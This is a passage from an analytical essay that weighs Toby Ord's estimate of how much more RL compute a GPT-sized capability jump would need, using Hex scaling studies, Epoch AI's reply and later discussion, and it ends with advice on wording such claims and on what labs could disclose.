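The relative numbers on the later o1 chart rule out the unequal spans assumed in the top and bottom rows. With a ratio of 1.82 or 2, the forecast still ranges from 4,300 to 1,000,000, mostly because of the exchange rate rather than the chart. Rounding 1.82 up to 2 changes the last column by a factor of 3.5.

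The spread looks smaller when converted to years. At Epoch AI's estimate of roughly fivefold yearly growth in training compute, a 4,300-fold increase takes about 5 years and a millionfold increase nearly 9, compared with 3 years for 100 times more pretraining. Ord's electricity comparison gives good reason to doubt that compute could keep growing this fast for 9 years. So on these slopes, it is fairly safe to say that a GPT-sized jump takes much longer through RL alone, but not that it takes 1,000,000 times as much compute.

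### What the exchange-rate studies measured

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, studied Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own sides of a board. The experiments used AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself and searches a tree of possible moves before each turn. Jones trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes, saved 2,800 snapshots and played them against each other. On the 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a 15-fold increase in the inference compute used for search. At that rate, 100 times more training compute could replace about 225 times more inference compute, less than a quarter of Ord's 1,000.

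The largest of these runs used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly five billion times less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. But the kind of training is a bigger problem than the scale. AlphaZero's self-play is RL, but Ord's chain uses the result as an exchange rate for pretraining. In Hex, RL gave slightly better returns than inference, since matching 100 times more search took about 50 times more training. On the o1 chart, matching the same increase in inference takes thousands of times more training. The two results don't have to conflict, because Jones added compute partly by making the networks larger, while the o1 dots probably come from one model. Still, the forecast depends on RL scaling badly, so it is odd to base it on a measurement in which RL scales well.

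Ord's other source is *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a 2023 report by Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI. They examined five techniques that let a developer use more training compute and less inference compute, or the reverse. The table shows the largest trade they found for each technique, in orders of magnitude.

| Technique | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the balance of model size and data | 1.2 | 0.7 |
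| Tree search in Hex | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pruning (removing parts of a trained network) | About 1 | About 1 |
| Many attempts, with cheap checking of answers | 3 | 6 |
| Many attempts, with only a few submissions allowed | 1 | 1.45 |
| Chain of thought | Not measured | Not measured |

Chain of thought, or written reasoning, is the technique closest to what o1 does. Villalobos and Atkinson found little data on how its benefits grow with compute. They also noted that developers tend to switch such techniques on or off rather than vary them gradually.

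For tasks that involve sequential reasoning or split into easier parts, they expected that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute could save about two orders of magnitude of training compute. Ord's 1,000 is the top of that range. The only technique in the table that saves that much training compute by itself is making many attempts when checking them takes little compute. A developer would therefore usually have to combine techniques, and they expected the benefits to overlap in most cases. They declined to give a precise general rate because techniques and tasks vary so much.

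Even within Hex, the rate wasn't constant. Villalobos and Atkinson found that for weak players, a bit more than 1.6 orders of magnitude of inference compute replaced one of training compute. For strong players, 1.1 orders of magnitude of inference replaced 1.6 of training. The trade-off disappeared as players approached perfect play. The two sources are not fully independent, because Villalobos and Atkinson reused Jones's code and data.

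*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a later paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares how many tokens language models need to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. A model with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300. MIRI gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but its token counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, which is almost the same as in Hex. The difference in FLOP is probably smaller, because a model with less training compute usually has fewer parameters and uses less compute per token. If the better-trained model had three times as many parameters, the 14-fold difference in tokens would be less than a fivefold difference in compute.

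Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* puts the useful range of this exchange at "often a few orders of magnitude", with diminishing returns beyond it. Ord's single GPT-sized jump already uses three orders of magnitude on the inference side.

### Whether low information per FLOP changes the slope

Ord supported his result with a theoretical argument from an earlier essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative). In pretraining, a model learns from every token by comparing its prediction with the real text. In RL on problems with right or wrong answers, it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. Ord estimated that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining, and wrote that the poor scaling "fits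 with" this.

Jacob, the commenter who had worked through the effect of answer length with him, pointed out a gap in the argument. If RL always needs the same multiple of pretraining's compute, its curve shifts on a log-x chart but keeps the same slope. Suppose pretraining reaches a score of 50% with 10²⁰ FLOP and 60% with 10²¹, and RL needs 10,000 times as much compute for each score. RL then reaches 50% with 10²⁴ FLOP and 60% with 10²⁵, so both methods gain 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

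For RL to have a lower slope, its information per FLOP would have to fall faster during training than it does in pretraining. Jacob thought this could happen in several ways. Longer answers spread the same bit over more tokens. A model that is nearly always right learns less from each result, because at 95% accuracy a right-or-wrong result carries only about 0.3 bits on average. A model may also overfit, learning things specific to its training problems that don't help on the benchmark. He expected overfitting to ease as RL became expensive, because companies would have more reason to invest in better training problems.

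Jacob guessed that RL would need 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude as pretraining, while Ord's reasoning implies 3 times as many. On Jacob's guess, a GPT-sized jump would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute. Ord replied that he had meant a qualitative connection, and he agreed that the theory wasn't quite the right shape to explain the data. The revised preprint keeps the sentence that links the two. Low information per FLOP may help explain why RL needs so much compute, but it doesn't add independent evidence for the slope. In the same discussion, Ord said a GPT-sized jump would need 100,000 times current total training compute, a tenth of the figure in his paper, which suggests he treats that figure as a rough estimate.

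### Epoch AI's reply

In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI accepts much of Ord's argument. It agrees that for tasks a model can already solve with more inference, adding inference often seems more efficient than adding RL. It suggests that Ord may have underestimated inference, because his figures mostly cover longer reasoning and leave out methods such as picking the best of many attempts. It also agrees that RL helps largely by making longer outputs useful, and that users pay for those outputs every time.

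Epoch AI adds that RL can enable a model to do tasks it previously couldn't do with any amount of inference. There is no exchange rate for such tasks, so Ord's chain can't account for this benefit.

The reply disputes the slope partly because the axis numbers are missing, there are few data points, and outsiders can't see the details. A more serious objection for a forecast is that RL methods have probably improved since o3. The ScaleRL experiments show a steeper curve, and Epoch AI argues that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the training cost. Since then, companies have probably built better and more varied training problems, and they have put much of their effort into applying RL outside mathematics and programming.

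If better methods doubled the slope of the RL line and left the inference line unchanged, the exponent ratio would fall from 2 to 1, and Ord's 1,000,000 would become 1,000. Epoch AI gives no such measurement for a frontier model, and better training could also make the inference line steeper, in which case the ratio would change less. The objection is therefore a reason to extend the range downwards, but it doesn't provide a new estimate.

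Epoch AI's other main argument is that the price of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, which it estimates "very roughly". The price falls because chips improve, smaller models learn to imitate larger ones, software generates each token more cheaply, and developers train models to reason more concisely. On FrontierMath, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million in December. The newer model costs more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year, which is the low end of Epoch AI's range. At the high end, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

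The reply also gives reasons the fall might slow or be partly an illusion. Models below a certain size may never be good at long, varied tasks. Models trained to imitate larger ones seem more brittle, and they do especially well on benchmarks, which researchers use to measure the fall.

In the online discussion of his essay, Ord had allowed for costs falling by about half an order of magnitude, or threefold, a year. A GPT-sized jump that needs 1,000 times more inference would come down to today's price in about 6 years at Ord's rate, and in 3 to 4 years at Epoch AI's. Falling prices shorten the time a new capability stays expensive, but its first use is still expensive.

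A company can also scale both RL and inference. At Ord's exchange rates, 100 times more of each would together equal a GPT-sized jump, if the gains simply add up. The 1,000,000-fold figure applies only to a company that relies on RL.

### Developments since October 2025

New models kept raising the top scores on capability indices through 2026. These gains neither confirm nor refute Ord's slope, because companies have not published the RL compute behind those models. Suppose a new model scores 15 points higher than its predecessor with the same number of tokens. If the company used 10 times as much RL compute, the slope is 15 points per order of magnitude, close to Ord's reading of the o1 chart. If it used 1,000 times as much, the slope is 5. If the gain came from better pretraining, it is not evidence about RL.

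Spending on inference is no better a test. Epoch AI reported on its *AI scaling* page in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold. That fits Ord's expectation that inference would become the main form of scaling, but agent capacity would also grow if companies had more customers or more efficient systems.

Ord has since restated his view in more modest terms. The prediction discussed in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026) is that the "tail-wind" that has driven much of AI progress since 2020 will halve in strength. Ben West, a participant, asked whether the argument implied repeated halving, to a half in one generation and a quarter in the next. On a straight log-x line, a lower slope reduces the yearly gain once, and the gain then stays constant as long as compute keeps growing at the same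 rate. Repeated halving would require compute growth to slow as well.

A forum post from the same month, *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, raises a different problem with treating token counts as the compute that progress requires. A longer task usually takes more tokens, just as it takes a person more hours. If a model writes ten times as much because its project is ten times as large, its returns to inference haven't worsened, so a curve like OpenAI's should include only extra tokens used on the same task.

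In other comments from 2026, Ord argued that RL mostly improves models at tasks that companies care enough to train for and whose answers a program can check. He thinks benchmark scores have therefore become a less reliable guide to everything else a model does. If he is right, a rising index overstates general progress.

He also noted that published inference curves end before they reach the length of a current model's context window, which is 1 million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol. Beyond that length, a model has to work from compressed notes on its own reasoning, and he guesses that the slope would be slightly lower. This affects his own chain, because 1,000 times more inference turns a 10,000-token answer into 10 million tokens, which is ten times the limit.

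### How to word a claim

A writer can avoid most of these problems by matching the wording to the evidence. The table uses the o1 case.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| Axis marked "log scale", no numbers | "o1's AIME score rose in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of RL compute." |
| Relative numbers on one panel | "o1's score rose from about 33% to about 66% as RL compute increased 100-fold." |
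| Relative numbers on both panels | "Per tenfold increase in compute, o1 gained about half as much on AIME from RL as from inference." |
| The same, with the lines extended | "If both trends continued, matching 100 times more inference would take thousands of times more RL compute, perhaps 10,000." |
| The same, with an outside exchange rate | "If older results on training and inference also apply, a GPT-sized jump from RL alone might take anywhere from 4,000 to 1,000,000 times more RL compute." |

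Each wording includes what the writer measured or assumed, and the range widens with more assumptions. No row supports the claim that RL has stopped working. The sentence should include the model and the test, because "RL scales half as well as inference" generalizes from one company's results on one contest. A forecast also needs a date, since a slope from 2024 may not describe the methods of 2026.

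### What a company could disclose

Companies could make these charts checkable without revealing how much compute they use, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Relative axis numbers matter most. In the o1 case, they narrow the range of plausible exponent ratios from 1.21–2.73 to about 1.8–2.

The unit comes next: whether the axis counts FLOP, GPU-hours, tokens or training steps, and whether it includes fine-tuning and the scoring of answers. The number of runs would tell readers whether the dots are snapshots of one model or separate experiments, and so how much independent evidence the line contains. With the number of attempts per problem, they could calculate how much of a gain might be noise. All of this fits into a caption:

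> RL compute is measured in FLOP, relative to the first dot. It includes writing and scoring answers and updating the model, but not fine-tuning. The dots are snapshots of one run. Each score is an average over 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

Readers would need RL compute as a share of pretraining compute to check a forecast of cost as well as a slope. That figure is more sensitive, because anyone with an outside estimate of the pretraining compute could use it to calculate the absolute amount of RL compute. Even a rounded share, such as "about 10%", would show whether using ten times as much RL compute nearly doubles the training bill or barely changes it.
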